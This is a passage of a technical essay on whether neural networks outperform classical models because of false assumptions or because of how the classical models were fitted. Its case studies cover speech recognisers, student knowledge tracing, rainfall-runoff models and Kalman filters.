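The attention model gained more from extra data, which suggests that estimation error was a large part of its deficit. Another group narrowed the gap without more recordings by training its attention model on artificially altered copies of the same audio, reaching an error rate of 5.8 per cent.

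By 2025 the order had changed. In *A Comparative Analysis on ASR System Combination*, Bayoumi, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) trained five designs on the same 960 hours of speech. All five processed the sound with a Conformer, a type of network that combines convolution with attention. They differed mainly in how many earlier outputs each new output could depend on.

| Design | Earlier outputs taken into account | Word error rate, noisier test set |
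|---|---|---|
| CTC | None | 6.6% |
| Hidden Markov hybrid, single phones | None | 6.5% |
| Hidden Markov hybrid, phone pairs | One | 6.0% |
| Transducer | One | 6.3% |
| Attention | All | 5.4% |

Error falls as the context grows, as one would expect if the independence assumptions did harm. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since the attention model had 98 million parameters against about 75 million for the others, and only the others had an external language model, which was built from word counts. But the error rates differ by at most 1.2 points. Bayoumi and colleagues reduced the phone-pair hybrid's error by more than that, from 6.0 to 4.2 per cent, by adding a neural language model and a short round of discriminative training.

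These differences are small next to the 13 points that Lüscher and colleagues gained by replacing the normal distributions, which suggests that the remaining independence assumptions cause few errors in a good recogniser. The false assumption in the classical systems did cause errors, and the network in a hybrid probably removed some of them by using more than a single frame. But the network also replaced the simple distributions of sound with far more flexible ones, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the 13-point gain came from each change.

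### Which designs lead now

Attention models now have the lowest error rates. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a leaderboard that, on 27 March 2026, ranked 86 systems by their average word error rate on several sets of short English recordings. The best system, Cohere Labs Transcribe, combined a Conformer with an attention decoder and had an error rate of 5.42 per cent. The best transducer came tenth with 6.05 per cent, and the best CTC system came 34th with 7.40 per cent. The list of open-source designs contains no hidden Markov hybrid.

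The ranking is weak evidence about assumptions because the systems differ in size and training data. Six of the top ten use a large language model as the decoder, so they start with what it learned from very large amounts of text. This knowledge plays the role that the language model played in classical recognisers. The ranking also has exceptions. NVIDIA's best transducer, with 0.6 billion parameters, beat the same company's attention model, which has a billion. The transducer was also more than six times as fast as the top-ranked system, and speed is the main reason many engineers accept the stricter assumptions of transducers and CTC.

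CTC and transducer systems can still benefit from a separate language model. On LibriSpeech, *A Systematic Comparison of Search Space Complexity and Efficiency* (2026) found the lowest error rates when a neural word-level language model helped these systems choose between transcripts. The benefit may be smaller for larger systems trained on more speech.

According to *Federated Heterogeneous Language Model Optimization for Hybrid Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), companies still use hidden Markov hybrids widely because engineers can trace an error to one component and adapt the acoustic model or the language model alone. Hybrids are also useful because they can need far less speech and computing, according to *How I Built ASR for Endangered Languages with a Spoken Dictionary* (2025). For a language with few recordings, a hybrid can take its pronunciations from a dictionary and its word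 sequences from books and news, since text is often easier to find than speech.

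## What happens to the gap when assumptions are relaxed or added one at a time?

The resampling experiments changed the speech but not the recogniser. Researchers in two other fields changed the model instead. Those studying tutoring software started with a classical model that a neural network had outperformed, and relaxed the classical model's assumptions one at a time. Hydrologists predicting river flow did the same, but they also added an assumption to the better-performing network by building in a law of physics.

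### Predicting a student's next answer

Tutoring programs choose exercises partly by predicting whether a student will get the next one right. For about two decades the main method was Bayesian knowledge tracing, a hidden Markov model like the one for the wristband, but with the hidden states "has mastered the skill" and "has not". Each skill has four parameters: the probabilities that a student has mastered it before the first exercise, masters it during a given exercise, guesses right without mastery, and slips despite mastery.

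Suppose a student has a 0.4 chance of having already mastered a skill, a 0.2 chance of learning it from an exercise, a 0.25 chance of guessing the right answer without mastery, and a 0.1 chance of answering wrongly despite mastery. The chance that the first answer is right is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.51. A right answer raises the probability of mastery to 0.36/0.51, or about 0.71, and the chance of having learned from the exercise raises it further to 0.76.

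Teachers would doubt several of the model's assumptions. It treats mastery as all or nothing and assumes that students never forget a skill they have mastered. Someone has to specify in advance which skill each exercise needs. It also models each skill separately, so a student's success with fractions has no effect on the predictions for decimals.

Because the model assumes that students never forget a skill, its predictions change slowly when a student starts making mistakes. With the numbers above, a student who gives ten right answers and then three wrong ones still has a predicted 90 per cent chance of getting the next exercise right, because the model attributes the mistakes to slips. The estimated probability of mastery falls below one half only after nine wrong answers in a row. If the model allowed students to forget the skill with probability 0.1 after each exercise, the predicted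 chance after three mistakes would be 40 per cent.

In 2015, Piech and colleagues introduced deep knowledge tracing, which replaces the separate models with one recurrent network. The network takes a student's whole history in order, with all skills mixed together, and predicts the probability of success on each possible next exercise. Its hidden units are long short-term memory (LSTM) units, which can hold a value until some input changes it. With 200 such units and 50 skills, the network has roughly 250,000 parameters, compared with 200 for Bayesian knowledge tracing.

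The usual score in this field is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots true positives against false positives at every decision threshold. It equals the probability that the model predicts a higher chance of success for a random right answer than for a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Only the order of the predictions matters, so a model can have a high AUC even if all its probabilities are too high.

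Piech and colleagues reported a 25 per cent gain in AUC over the best earlier result on Assistments, a dataset of answers from a school mathematics tutoring program. They reported an AUC of 0.86 for their network and 0.67 for Bayesian knowledge tracing.

### Relaxing the old model's assumptions

Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016), in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*, looked for patterns in students' answers that the network could use and the older model could not. They proposed four:

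1. Recent answers matter most. A distracted student may do badly on several exercises in a row. On the Assistments data, a one-parameter model that simply averaged past answers, with a half-life of about five exercises, fitted better than standard knowledge tracing.
2. The order of exercises across skills matters. Students learn more when exercises on two skills alternate than when they come in blocks, but the standard model sorts the answers by skill and loses this order.
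3. Some skills resemble one another, so progress in one predicts progress in another.
4. Students differ in ability. The correlation between a student's accuracy on the skills studied so far and on the next skill was 0.39.

Khajah and colleagues then gave the older model three extensions, all previously proposed by them or others. The first used one extra parameter to allow forgetting. Exercises on other skills count as further chances to forget, so with a forgetting probability of 0.1, doing two of them between two exercises on the same skill raises the chance of having forgotten that skill from 10 to 27 per cent. Forgetting makes the model sensitive to recent answers and, to some extent, to the order of exercises. The second extension started from the experts' grouping of exercises into skills and searched for a better one. The third estimated each student's ability and adjusted the guess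 and slip probabilities to match.

They tested these on four data sets. Two came from Piech and colleagues: Assistments and a synthetic set of simulated students. Piech's third data set, from Khan Academy, was not public, and they could not get permission to use it. The other two came from a college engineering course in statics and a semester of Spanish exercises. The table gives the AUC of the model with all three extensions and of the network.

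| Data set | Students | Extended knowledge tracing | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistments | School pupils, mathematics | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Synthetic | Simulated, 50 exercises each | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Statics | 333 college students | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Spanish | 182 middle-school pupils | 0.85 | 0.84 |

On average, the two methods did equally well. The extensions that helped varied by dataset. In the synthetic set, the labels identified only the exercise, so finding the hidden skills accounted for most of the rise from 0.62 to 0.80. On the Spanish data, the extensions helped very little, which suggests that the standard assumptions did little harm there.

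When Khajah and colleagues ran the standard model on Assistments themselves, they got an AUC of 0.73 instead of 0.67, which accounts for about 0.06 of the original gap of 0.19. They concluded that the difference probably came from the method of scoring. One can calculate a single AUC over the answers to all skills together, or calculate one for each skill and average them. Suppose students get 80 per cent of the exercises right on an easy skill and 40 per cent on an equally common hard one, and a model predicts exactly those two rates for everybody. The average AUC is 0.50, because every student gets the same prediction within each skill. Over both skills together the AUC is 0.71, because the model ranks easy exercises above hard ones. Piech and colleagues' code scored the network on all answers together, while their figure for the standard model is close to what separate scoring gives.

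This difference accounts for 0.06 of the gap, or 31.6 per cent. Allowing forgetting raised the older model from 0.73 to 0.83, which closed about half of the original gap and left 0.03. Khajah and colleagues report the share closed as 50.6 per cent, although their rounded scores give 52.6. When they let the skill search start from individual exercises instead of the experts' skill labels, the older model reached 0.90 and outperformed the network. The network had received only the skill labels, so the comparison is not like for like, and they said they would not be surprised if the network did as well with the same information.

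They concluded that the network succeeded because it was flexible, and that it had not discovered a new representation of what students know. They acknowledged that the network needed no analysis of how students learn, whereas they had to find and fix each weakness of the older model separately.

### Is the added feature the one the network used?

An extension that closes the gap can produce the better predictions, but the network may produce them in another way. On Assistments, for example, adding either forgetting or estimates of students' abilities raised the older model's score, and adding all three extensions did no better than adding either of these alone. Khajah and colleagues found this puzzling, since ability should help to predict performance on a new skill and forgetting should help within a skill.

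When the effects of two features overlap, the share of the gap that each explains depends on the order in which they are added. If either feature alone closes ten points of the gap and both together close the same ten, the one added first appears to explain all ten. Removing either one from the complete model leaves the gap unchanged, so neither appears to matter.

A parameter's name can also mislead. The standard model assumes that a slip on one exercise is independent of a slip on the next, which is false if a student's attention wanders for several minutes. A forgetting parameter partly makes up for this because it lets a run of mistakes lower the prediction quickly. The improvement from adding it is therefore good evidence that recent answers deserve more weight, but it does not show that students forgot anything.

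A fault in the data may have exaggerated even this effect. *When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?* (Gervet, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) reports that another group found that the public data contained duplicate rows and that Piech and colleagues had misunderstood the format. If a row appears twice, the first copy reveals the answer to the second. A network that follows the latest answer can exploit this, and so can knowledge tracing with forgetting, but the standard model hardly can. Khajah and colleagues used Piech and colleagues' training and test split, so their Assistments scores probably suffer from the same fault. When Gervet and colleagues prepared that year's data themselves, the network scored 0.757, well below 0.86, and a logistic regression scored 0.772.

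Gervet and colleagues compared logistic regression, hidden Markov models and deep networks on nine data sets. Their best logistic regression used the student's ability, the difficulty of the exercise, and counts of the student's earlier right and wrong answers, both on the skill being tested and overall. It performed best on four data sets, and the deep network performed best on the other five. Hidden Markov models trailed overall, although the version with Khajah and colleagues' extensions was competitive where it could run. That version took days to fit on large data sets, while the other two methods took less than two minutes.

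The size of the data set explained much of the pattern. On a large collection from the Chinese tutoring program Squirrel AI, the logistic regression was more accurate when trained on fewer than a million answers, and the network was more accurate above that. The number of students per exercise and per skill mattered more than the total number of answers. The 2009 Assistments data have a median of only ten students per exercise, and there the network did worse with individual exercises (0.702) than with skills (0.757). This is evidence against the guess that exercise labels would have raised the network to 0.90, as they had raised the older model. The network did better with expert skill labels, although its designers had advertised it as not needing them.

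Gervet and colleagues also tested the network with less information by training a separate one for each skill, so that none could use a student's answers on other skills.

| Data set | One network for all skills | One network per skill | Best logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistments 2012 | 0.771 | 0.701 | 0.751 |
| Assistments 2017 | 0.770 | 0.744 | 0.714 |
| Statics | 0.829 | 0.827 | 0.819 |
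| Squirrel | 0.772 | 0.745 | 0.765 |

On the statics course, the restricted network lost almost nothing, so its lead must come mainly from the order of the answers within each skill. Yet in Khajah and colleagues' tests, the extension that helped the older model most on this course was the estimate of a student's ability, which is useful mainly because it carries information from one skill to another. This suggests that the two methods reached similar scores partly by using different information, but the evidence is indirect because the two research groups prepared the data differently. On the 2012 Assistments data, the restricted network lost its lead, though some of that loss may be estimation error because each separate network had less data to learn from.

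The opposite mistake is also possible, because a feature that matters to the network may not close the gap when added to a simpler model. On the 2017 data, Gervet and colleagues added counts of right and wrong answers over the past hour, day, week and month to the logistic regression, and its AUC rose from 0.714 to 0.717. The same counts raised a small two-layer network from 0.713 to 0.761, close to the recurrent network's 0.770. The counts were useful only to a model that could combine them non-linearly, so testing the logistic regression alone would have wrongly suggested that recent timing was irrelevant.

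### Rivers, buckets and networks

Hydrologists have a similar dispute about predicting how much water a river carries each day from the weather over its catchment, the land that drains into it. Their classical tool is the conceptual or "bucket" model. It represents soil, snow and groundwater as stores, and uses simple rules for the flow between them. In the simplest version, with a single bucket, the water S stored at the end of day t is

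S_t = S_{t−1} + rain − evaporation − outflow, where outflow = S_{t−1}/k

With 100 millimetres in store and k = 20 days, 5 millimetres reach the river. Working models such as the Swedish HBV and the American Sacramento have several stores and more parameters, which hydrologists usually calibrate separately for each catchment. According to the review *Scientific machine learning in Hydrology* (2025), these models are easy to interpret and need little data, but their fixed structure and hand-made formulas limit how well they adapt to different places.

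Over the past decade, LSTM networks trained on hundreds of catchments at once have beaten classical models. The networks receive daily weather and fixed facts about each catchment, such as its area, soil and vegetation. Hydrologists compare the models by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is one minus the model's squared error divided by the squared error of predicting the river's average flow every day. A score of 1 is perfect, a score of 0.75 means that the model has a quarter of the squared error of predicting the average, and a negative score means that predicting the average would have been better. The scores below are medians over many catchments.

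All standard bucket models conserve water, so every millimetre of rain ends up in a store, in the air or in the river. An ordinary LSTM has no such constraint, so it can predict more water in a river than fell on its catchment. Although water is conserved in reality, the hydrologist Keith Beven suggested in 2020 that enforcing conservation might handicap a model, because the measured amounts of water do not balance.

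Suppose 1,000 millimetres of rain fall on a catchment in a year, of which 600 evaporate and 400 reach the river, but the rainfall record shows 1,100. A model that conserves water must account for the extra 100 millimetres. If evaporation is already at the limit set by the available energy, the surplus goes into the river, and the model predicts 25 per cent too much flow. Calibration could hide the error by raising evaporation, but the model would then be wrong whenever the error changed, say between summer and winter. A network that is not required to conserve water can learn that the rainfall record is too high in such catchments.

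Springs cause the same problem, since groundwater can cross from one catchment to another. A model that conserves water within the mapped boundary then uses the wrong boundary, although the conservation law still holds.

### Building the law into the network

In *MC-LSTM*, Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021) built an LSTM that has to conserve water. Each memory cell holds an amount of water. The network divides rainfall among the cells in shares that add up to one, then moves water between cells, again in shares that add up to one, and releases part of each cell's contents. If the cells hold 100 millimetres and 10 more fall, they hold 110 whatever shares the network has learned, and if 6 flow out, 104 remain. Temperature and other inputs affect only the shares. Some cells collect the water that evaporates or seeps away, and their outflow does not count as river flow.

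If Beven was right, this network should have lost most of the ordinary LSTM's lead. Hoedt and colleagues tested it on 447 American catchments against bucket models that specialist groups had calibrated. *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2023) describes a more direct test with 530 catchments and two rainfall products, Daymet and NLDAS. Daymet's rainfall totals over the eastern United States are higher than those of NLDAS, and probably too high.

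| Test | Ordinary LSTM | Water-conserving LSTM | Bucket model | Share of the gap due to conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoedt and colleagues | 0.763 | 0.744 | 0.676 | 22% |
| Frame and colleagues, Daymet rain | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 8% |
| Frame and colleagues, NLDAS rain | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0% |

The last column divides the loss from adding the law by the gap between the ordinary LSTM and the bucket model. The bucket model is the best one tested in the first row and the Sacramento model in the others. The shares for Frame and colleagues are rough because their scores have only two decimals, so the loss with Daymet could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 0.02. Still, the law accounts for a small part of the gap in all three rows.

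Beven was partly right about the data. With Daymet, the Sacramento model predicted far too much water in eastern rivers and scored lower than with NLDAS. Both LSTMs scored higher with Daymet, so that product must contain more useful information about river flow despite its bias. The Sacramento model could not use that information, even though Frame and colleagues had calibrated it on the biased data separately for each catchment. They concluded that the classical models' errors came more from hydrological theory than from the data.

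They describe the loss from adding the conservation law as an upper bound on the damage it does. This holds only if the law has no benefits, because the measured loss is the net effect of harm and benefit, and a true constraint normally has some benefits, as built-in symmetries do. The network's cells that collect lost water also make the law easier to satisfy, because they can absorb any surplus in the rainfall record, while a bucket model can evaporate only a limited amount. Conservation may therefore hurt a bucket model's predictions more than the network's. The experiments do show that the law alone doesn't keep a model from predicting well, because a network that satisfies it still easily beats the bucket models.

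A constraint can be hard to remove piece by piece. In tests on five catchments, Hoedt and colleagues broke the conservation rule in separate parts of their network, and each change lowered accuracy. Because the parts of the design depended on one another, relaxing one assumption did not bring the network closer to the ordinary LSTM, which scored better.

### Putting a network inside a bucket model

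Since conservation explains little of the gap, most of it must come from the other assumptions of bucket models, such as their flow rules and fixed parameters. One way to relax the fixed parameters is to have a network set new values every day. *Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models with physical outputs* (2022) did this with HBV, using an LSTM to set the parameters from weather data while the buckets still compute the flow.

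In *To bucket or not to bucket?*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024) tested a hybrid model, a bucket model whose parameters change daily, on 669 British catchments. The bucket model alone scored 0.76, the hybrid 0.84 and an ordinary LSTM 0.87, so letting the parameters change closed about three quarters of the gap. This does not establish that the bucket model's stores and pathways were right and only its fixed parameters were wrong.

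To check this, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues deliberately damaged the bucket model. In one version they replaced the whole structure with the two-parameter single bucket described above. In another, labelled "NonSense", they arranged the stores in a way that makes no hydrological sense. The network compensated for the damage, and the hybrids predicted streamflow almost as well as before. Good predictions from such a hybrid are therefore no evidence that its buckets describe the catchment correctly. The researchers advise against choosing between structures by how well the hybrids predict streamflow.

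The conservation law made little difference to the median score but lowered the hybrid's score considerably in some catchments. The hybrid had a negative score in 44 catchments, fewer than 7 per cent of the total, while the LSTM had one in only 3. Of those 44, 37 were also among the worst catchments for the bucket model alone, which points to faulty input data. The network could adjust the parameters, but the law prevented it from discarding rain that was recorded but never fell.

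Other hybrids close the gap by relaxing a different assumption, that one set of buckets can represent a whole catchment. The 2022 hybrid runs sixteen copies of HBV side by side, each with its own parameters, and averages their flows. *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (Xia, 2026) attributes most of the hybrid's gain to this change. In one comparison Xia cites, sixteen copies with fixed parameters scored 0.71 and one copy scored 0.63, while letting the network change parameters daily added only 0.018 to the 2022 hybrid's score. The averaging may capture variation in soil and slope within a catchment, but sixteen models also add a great deal of flexibility, which could explain the gain.

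### Refining the buckets until the gap closes

Xia used the approach that Khajah and colleagues had used with students, but on a larger scale. Xia started with CaRT, a bucket model with 11 parameters per catchment, and looked for systematic errors in its predictions. For each error, Xia chose a process from the hydrological literature that might explain it, added the process to the model, and kept it if predictions improved on a set of development years. AI agents did much of the building and testing, which cut the time for each attempt to a few hours.

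In rain-fed American catchments, the predicted flow was too low in spring and too high in autumn. The error followed the greening and dying back of plants, which draw water from the soil. Xia added a variable for vegetation activity, which lags behind air temperature. The finished model, CaRT⁺, has 35 parameters per catchment. A network sets them once from the catchment's fixed attributes, and the daily calculation uses no network. The table gives median scores for 2011 to 2019.

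| Model | Britain | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBV | 0.825 | 0.690 | 0.707 |
| CaRT | 0.845 | 0.723 | 0.750 |
| CaRT⁺ | 0.863 | 0.765 | 0.778 |
| LSTM | 0.869 | 0.751 | 0.762 |

The three bucket models in the table conserve water, and the last of them matches the network. Conserving water therefore doesn't prevent a model from reaching this accuracy, and the older models lacked a better description of how water moves through a catchment. The Australian column is the strongest evidence, because Xia fixed the structure of the model before using any Australian data. The match holds for single models, but an average of three LSTMs still beats an average of three copies of CaRT⁺ by about 0.01 on each continent, since separately trained LSTMs differ more and gain more from averaging.

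Xia then removed each group of refinements in turn and retrained the model. In the United States, the changes to evaporation contributed most, at 0.015, and the changes to the fast release of water from hillslopes contributed almost nothing, at 0.001. In Britain the order was reversed: evaporation contributed 0.001 and the fast release 0.006. The contributions of all five groups add up to 0.021 in the United States and 0.011 in Britain, less than the total gains over CaRT of 0.031 and 0.015. The groups overlap, so when one is removed the others partly take its place.

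Some refinements did not measurably change the median but mattered a great deal in a few places. For example, Costa Beck, a spring-fed stream in England, carries more water than falls on its catchment. The model scored −4.2 there without the group of refinements that lets water enter from outside the catchment, and 0.33 with that group.

CaRT⁺ and the LSTM also differed by region despite their equal medians. The LSTM did better in the semi-arid northern Great Plains and Texas, and CaRT⁺ did better in the upper Midwest and the east, so the two probably use the weather data differently. In American catchments that Xia had left out of training entirely, CaRT⁺ scored 0.03 lower than one of the two LSTM designs, mostly because of dry regions, where the fixed attributes contain too little information about how much rain is lost before it reaches the river.

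Xia leaves open whether the added processes are the real ones. The damaged hybrids showed that very different structures can predict the same river flow, so flow records alone cannot show which is right. Measurements of conditions inside the catchment can help. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues had their network drive a well-tested bucket model and trained it only on river flow, yet they could recover soil moisture from the model's stores. Xia proposes checking CaRT⁺ in a similar way against soil moisture, groundwater levels and evaporation.

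## Is the gap due to the model's structure or to what it was fitted to do?

In tutoring software and hydrology, researchers closed the gap by giving the classical model a better structure. But a classical model can also fall behind because engineers set its parameters by one criterion and judge it by another. A network trained directly on the second criterion then looks better, whatever its structure. Radar tracking and drone racing provide unusually clean tests of this, because researchers changed the objective while keeping the model or the method the same.

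### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter estimates the state of a moving object, such as its position and speed, from noisy measurements. Rudolf Kalman published it in 1960. It has the same layout as the wristband's hidden Markov model, except that the hidden state is a list of numbers instead of "asleep" or "awake". The state x and the measurement z follow

x_t = F x_{t−1} + w_t

z_t = H x_t + v_t

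The matrix F moves the state forward by one step, for instance by adding the speed to the position, and H picks out what the sensor measures. The term w_t is an unpredictable disturbance, such as a driver braking, and v_t is the sensor's error. Their covariance matrices, Q and R, describe the typical size of each and how its components are correlated.

At each step the filter updates an estimate x̂ of the state and a covariance P that describes the estimate's uncertainty. It first predicts:

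x̂⁻ = F x̂_{t−1} and P⁻ = F P_{t−1} Fᵀ + Q

Then it corrects the prediction with the new measurement:

K = P⁻Hᵀ (H P⁻Hᵀ + R)⁻¹

x̂_t = x̂⁻ + K (z_t − H x̂⁻) and P_t = P⁻ − K H P⁻

The matrix K, called the gain, sets how far the estimate moves towards the measurement. Suppose the last estimate put a car at 100 metres, with a variance of 5, and the car drives at a known 20 metres per second. A second later the filter predicts 120 metres. If Q adds 4 for unpredictable driving, the prediction has a variance of 9. The radar now reads 130 metres, and its error has a variance R of 16. The gain is 9/(9 + 16) = 0.36, so the new estimate is 123.6 metres, and its variance falls to 5.76. If an engineer had set R to 72, the gain would have been 1/9 and the estimate 121.1 metres. The gain depends only on the relative sizes of Q, R and the starting covariance, so multiplying all three by ten leaves it unchanged.

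Greenberg, Yannay and Mannor (2023), in *Optimization or Architecture*, list what the filter's optimality theorem assumes:

1. F and H are known and do not depend on the state.
2. The disturbances are independent from one step to the next and always have the same distribution, and so are the sensor's errors.
3. Q and R are the true covariances.
4. The starting estimate and its covariance match the distribution of starting states.

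If all four hold, no linear estimator has a smaller mean squared error. If the noise is also normally distributed, no nonlinear estimator does either.

### Two ways to set the noise levels

Engineers usually take F and H from physics, so they only have to set Q and R. The theorem suggests measuring the noise. If the training data contain the true states, perhaps because the tracked vehicles carried GPS receivers, an engineer can compute every past disturbance and sensor error by subtraction:

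Q = covariance of (x_{t+1} − F x_t)

R = covariance of (z_t − H x_t)

For normal noise, this is in effect the maximum-likelihood fit of the whole model, so it is a generative fit in Liang and Jordan's sense. Greenberg and colleagues call it the gold standard for this kind of data.

They propose to leave the filter's equations alone and choose Q and R to minimise the tracking error itself, summed over all training trajectories:

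Σ_t ‖x̂_t(z₁ … z_t; Q, R) − x_t‖²

Software can differentiate this sum through every prediction and correction and adjust Q and R by gradient descent, just as it would train a recurrent network. Q and R must remain valid covariance matrices, which cannot, for example, contain negative variances. Greenberg and colleagues therefore write each matrix as LLᵀ, where L has zeros above its diagonal and positive numbers on it, and adjust L instead. For a state of six numbers and a measurement of four, there are 21 + 10 = 31 numbers to learn. The refitted filter runs as fast as the old one because only the values in Q and R change.

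If the four assumptions hold, measuring the noise and minimising the error produce equally good filters once there is enough data. Any lasting difference between the filters therefore comes from a false assumption.

### A radar for which the true noise level is the wrong setting

Greenberg and colleagues wanted a tracking problem that violated a single assumption. Each simulated target flies in a straight line at constant speed, and the targets head in every direction, so F is exactly right and Q is zero. The radar measures each target's position and, from the Doppler shift of the echo, its radial speed (how fast it approaches or recedes). The errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 100 in each position coordinate and 5 in radial speed.

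The violated assumption concerns H. To predict a target's radial speed, the filter needs the direction from the radar to the target, which depends on the target's unknown position. The usual remedy is to use the direction of the measured position instead. Suppose a target 2,000 metres away flies at 200 metres per second across the line of sight, so its true radial speed is zero. If the measured position is 100 metres off in the direction of flight, the direction is wrong by 0.05 radians, and the filter predicts a radial speed of 200 × 0.05 = 10 metres per second. The Doppler reading is near zero, so the filter changes a velocity estimate that may have been right.

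The direction error therefore makes the Doppler reading less useful to the filter than it would be with its own noise alone. In the example, the reading's noise has a variance of 5² = 25, and the direction error adds 10² = 100, for an effective variance of 125. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the added variance grows with the square of the targets' typical speed, assuming for simplicity that direction errors are independent of velocity.

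Noise estimation recovered the true values, and so set the Doppler noise far too low for this filter. Direct minimisation raised it about thirteenfold relative to the position noise, without any information about the error in H, and the mean squared error on new targets fell from 152 to 84. The correction had to be made to one entry of R, because multiplying the whole matrix by the same factor changes nothing when Q is zero.

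### Limiting a model and misdirecting its fit

A false assumption can limit what a model can express. This causes approximation error, which only a richer or truer model can remove. A false assumption can also misdirect the fitting, as with naive Bayes and the fever recorded twice. This is criterion mismatch, and engineers can remove it without changing the model's structure.

One can measure both effects on the toy radar problem. Greenberg and colleagues also tried the extended Kalman filter, which approximates a curved relationship between state and measurement with a straight line at the current estimate. The table gives the mean squared errors.

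| Filter | Noise estimated | Error minimised |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 151.7 | 84.2 |
| Extended | 92.8 | 79.4 |

Once both filters have been fitted to the task, the linear structure worsens performance by about 5 points. Comparing the two filters only with estimated noise would lead an analyst to put that loss at 59 points. The extended filter's more accurate structure does help when the noise is estimated, but mostly by offsetting errors introduced by the fitting.

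The better structure does not always help, either. The researchers built four more realistic radar scenarios, with features such as mostly horizontal flight, turns, and noise that is independent in the radar's spherical coordinates. In all four, the extended filter did worse than the linear one when the noise was estimated. Minimising the error beat estimating the noise in all 20 comparisons, which covered four versions of the filter on the toy problem and in each of the four new scenarios. The benefit of minimising the error reached 57 per cent on the toy problem for a linear filter that described the radar's noise in spherical coordinates, but was less than 1 per cent for the ordinary linear filter in two of the more realistic scenarios.

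### A neural filter against a refitted linear one

Greenberg and colleagues built a filter around an LSTM network for a radar problem, and it clearly beat the Kalman filter. While checking which parts of the network mattered, they noticed that the two filters differed in how they had been fitted as well as in structure.

They then compared the standard filter, the network and the refitted linear filter on simulated targets that speed up, slow down and turn. The network beat the standard filter, but the refitted linear filter beat the network, even though the straight-line motion model is false for such targets, which one would expect to favour a flexible network. The ranking was the same for targets that changed speed without turning.

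With turning targets, refitting reduced the linear filter's squared error by only 6 per cent, from 125.9 to 118.8, so the network's lead over the standard filter was apparently smaller than that. A network can in principle learn to recognise that a target has started to turn and change its behaviour in response, which a linear filter cannot do. But this network, trained on 1,500 simulated targets, did worse than the refitted linear filter, so it got no visible benefit from its flexibility. Other variants of the network gave similar results. A better design or more data might still outperform the refitted filter.

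To test whether the standard filter lost because of poor noise estimates, the researchers gave one version the exact covariance of the radar's noise. For targets flying at constant speed, its error was 102.3, the same as with the estimated noise, whereas fitting the filter to minimise error reduced it to 89.2. With turning targets, the standard filter's error on new cases even increased as the training set grew, because the extra data brought Q and R closer to values that were wrong for the task.

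Refitting also reduced error outside radar. It cut the squared error in predicting each pedestrian's position in the next video frame by 18 per cent, and the error in a car's position in simulated driving with a laser sensor by 10 per cent. It lowered the sensor noise setting in the driving case, whereas it had raised one in the toy radar. These tests compared only the two ways of fitting a Kalman filter, so they do not show how a network would have performed.

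The approach needs training data in which the true states are known, but engineers often have only the measurements. A real radar problem prompted the work, but the radar targets were simulated. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best Q and R. An earlier version of the paper, *The Fragility of Noise Estimation in Kalman Filter* (Greenberg, Mannor and Yannay, 2021), also acknowledges that the refitted values no longer have an independent physical meaning. Multiplying all the covariances by ten leaves the estimates unchanged, so minimising squared error cannot determine the covariances' overall scale. The uncertainty P that the filter computes may therefore be far from its real uncertainty.

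### KalmanNet and later learned filters

Greenberg and colleagues list ten studies that compared a neural network with a less thoroughly fitted Kalman filter. One of them introduced *KalmanNet*, the best-known learned filter (Revach, Shlezinger and colleagues, 2021). KalmanNet uses the Kalman filter's prediction and correction equations, but a small recurrent network computes the gain K. It therefore needs F and H, or approximations to them, but not Q or R.

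When the model was linear and exactly right, KalmanNet matched the Kalman filter. Revach and colleagues trained it on sequences of 20 steps and tested it on sequences of 200, where its squared error was within 1 per cent of the optimum. An ordinary recurrent network that mapped measurements straight to states did nearly as well at 20 steps but diverged at 200, with an error about a hundred million times larger. Here the correct built-in structure let KalmanNet generalise to longer sequences.

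KalmanNet's main advantage came when the assumed model was wrong. In one test the state followed a sine function with four constants. When the classical filters had the exact constants, the extended Kalman filter was slightly more accurate than KalmanNet at low noise. When all the methods had slightly wrong constants, KalmanNet's squared error was between 10 and 43 per cent of the best classical filter's, depending on the noise level.

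The complaint about unequal fitting is only partly fair to this study, because Revach and colleagues did tune the classical filters' covariances, usually by grid search, when the model was wrong. But the classical filters had to keep the wrong values of the four constants, which could have been estimated from the true states in KalmanNet's training data. *Neural Kalman Filtering for Unknown Dynamics* (2026) shows how much such estimates can matter. For an object moving in a circle, which is a linear problem, a simple regression on the training data recovered F, and the filters that used this estimate nearly matched the optimal one. The learned filters also came close but had no advantage.

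Revach and colleagues' best evidence that structure limits the classical filter comes from the Lorenz system, three equations with chaotic behaviour. When the sensor reported the state in spherical coordinates, the extended Kalman filter had the exact equations, but its squared error was still roughly 35 times KalmanNet's at one noise level. The filter's straight-line approximation probably fails here. Refitting the covariances might close some of the gap, as it did on the toy radar problem.

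Later papers mostly repeat the comparison with a wrong model. In *Unscented KalmanNet* (2026), three learned filters beat a classical one on a Lorenz system with wrong parameters. *Differentiable Adaptive Kalman Filtering via Optimal Transport* (2025) uses an extended Kalman filter with the true covariances as an "oracle benchmark", although on a nonlinear problem the true covariances may not be the best settings.

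KalmanNet has also done worse than a classical filter on real data. Engineers at Mercedes-Benz trained it on about 5,000 sequences of car radar data and compared it with an interacting multiple model filter, which runs several Kalman filters with different motion models and weights each by how well it fits the latest measurements. *Performance Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based State Estimation* (Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the classical filter had the smaller error on almost every measure in two test drives, although nobody had tuned it for those drives. When the tracked car drove figures of eight, KalmanNet's position error was 14 per cent larger than the classical filter's, and its velocity error was more than twice as large.

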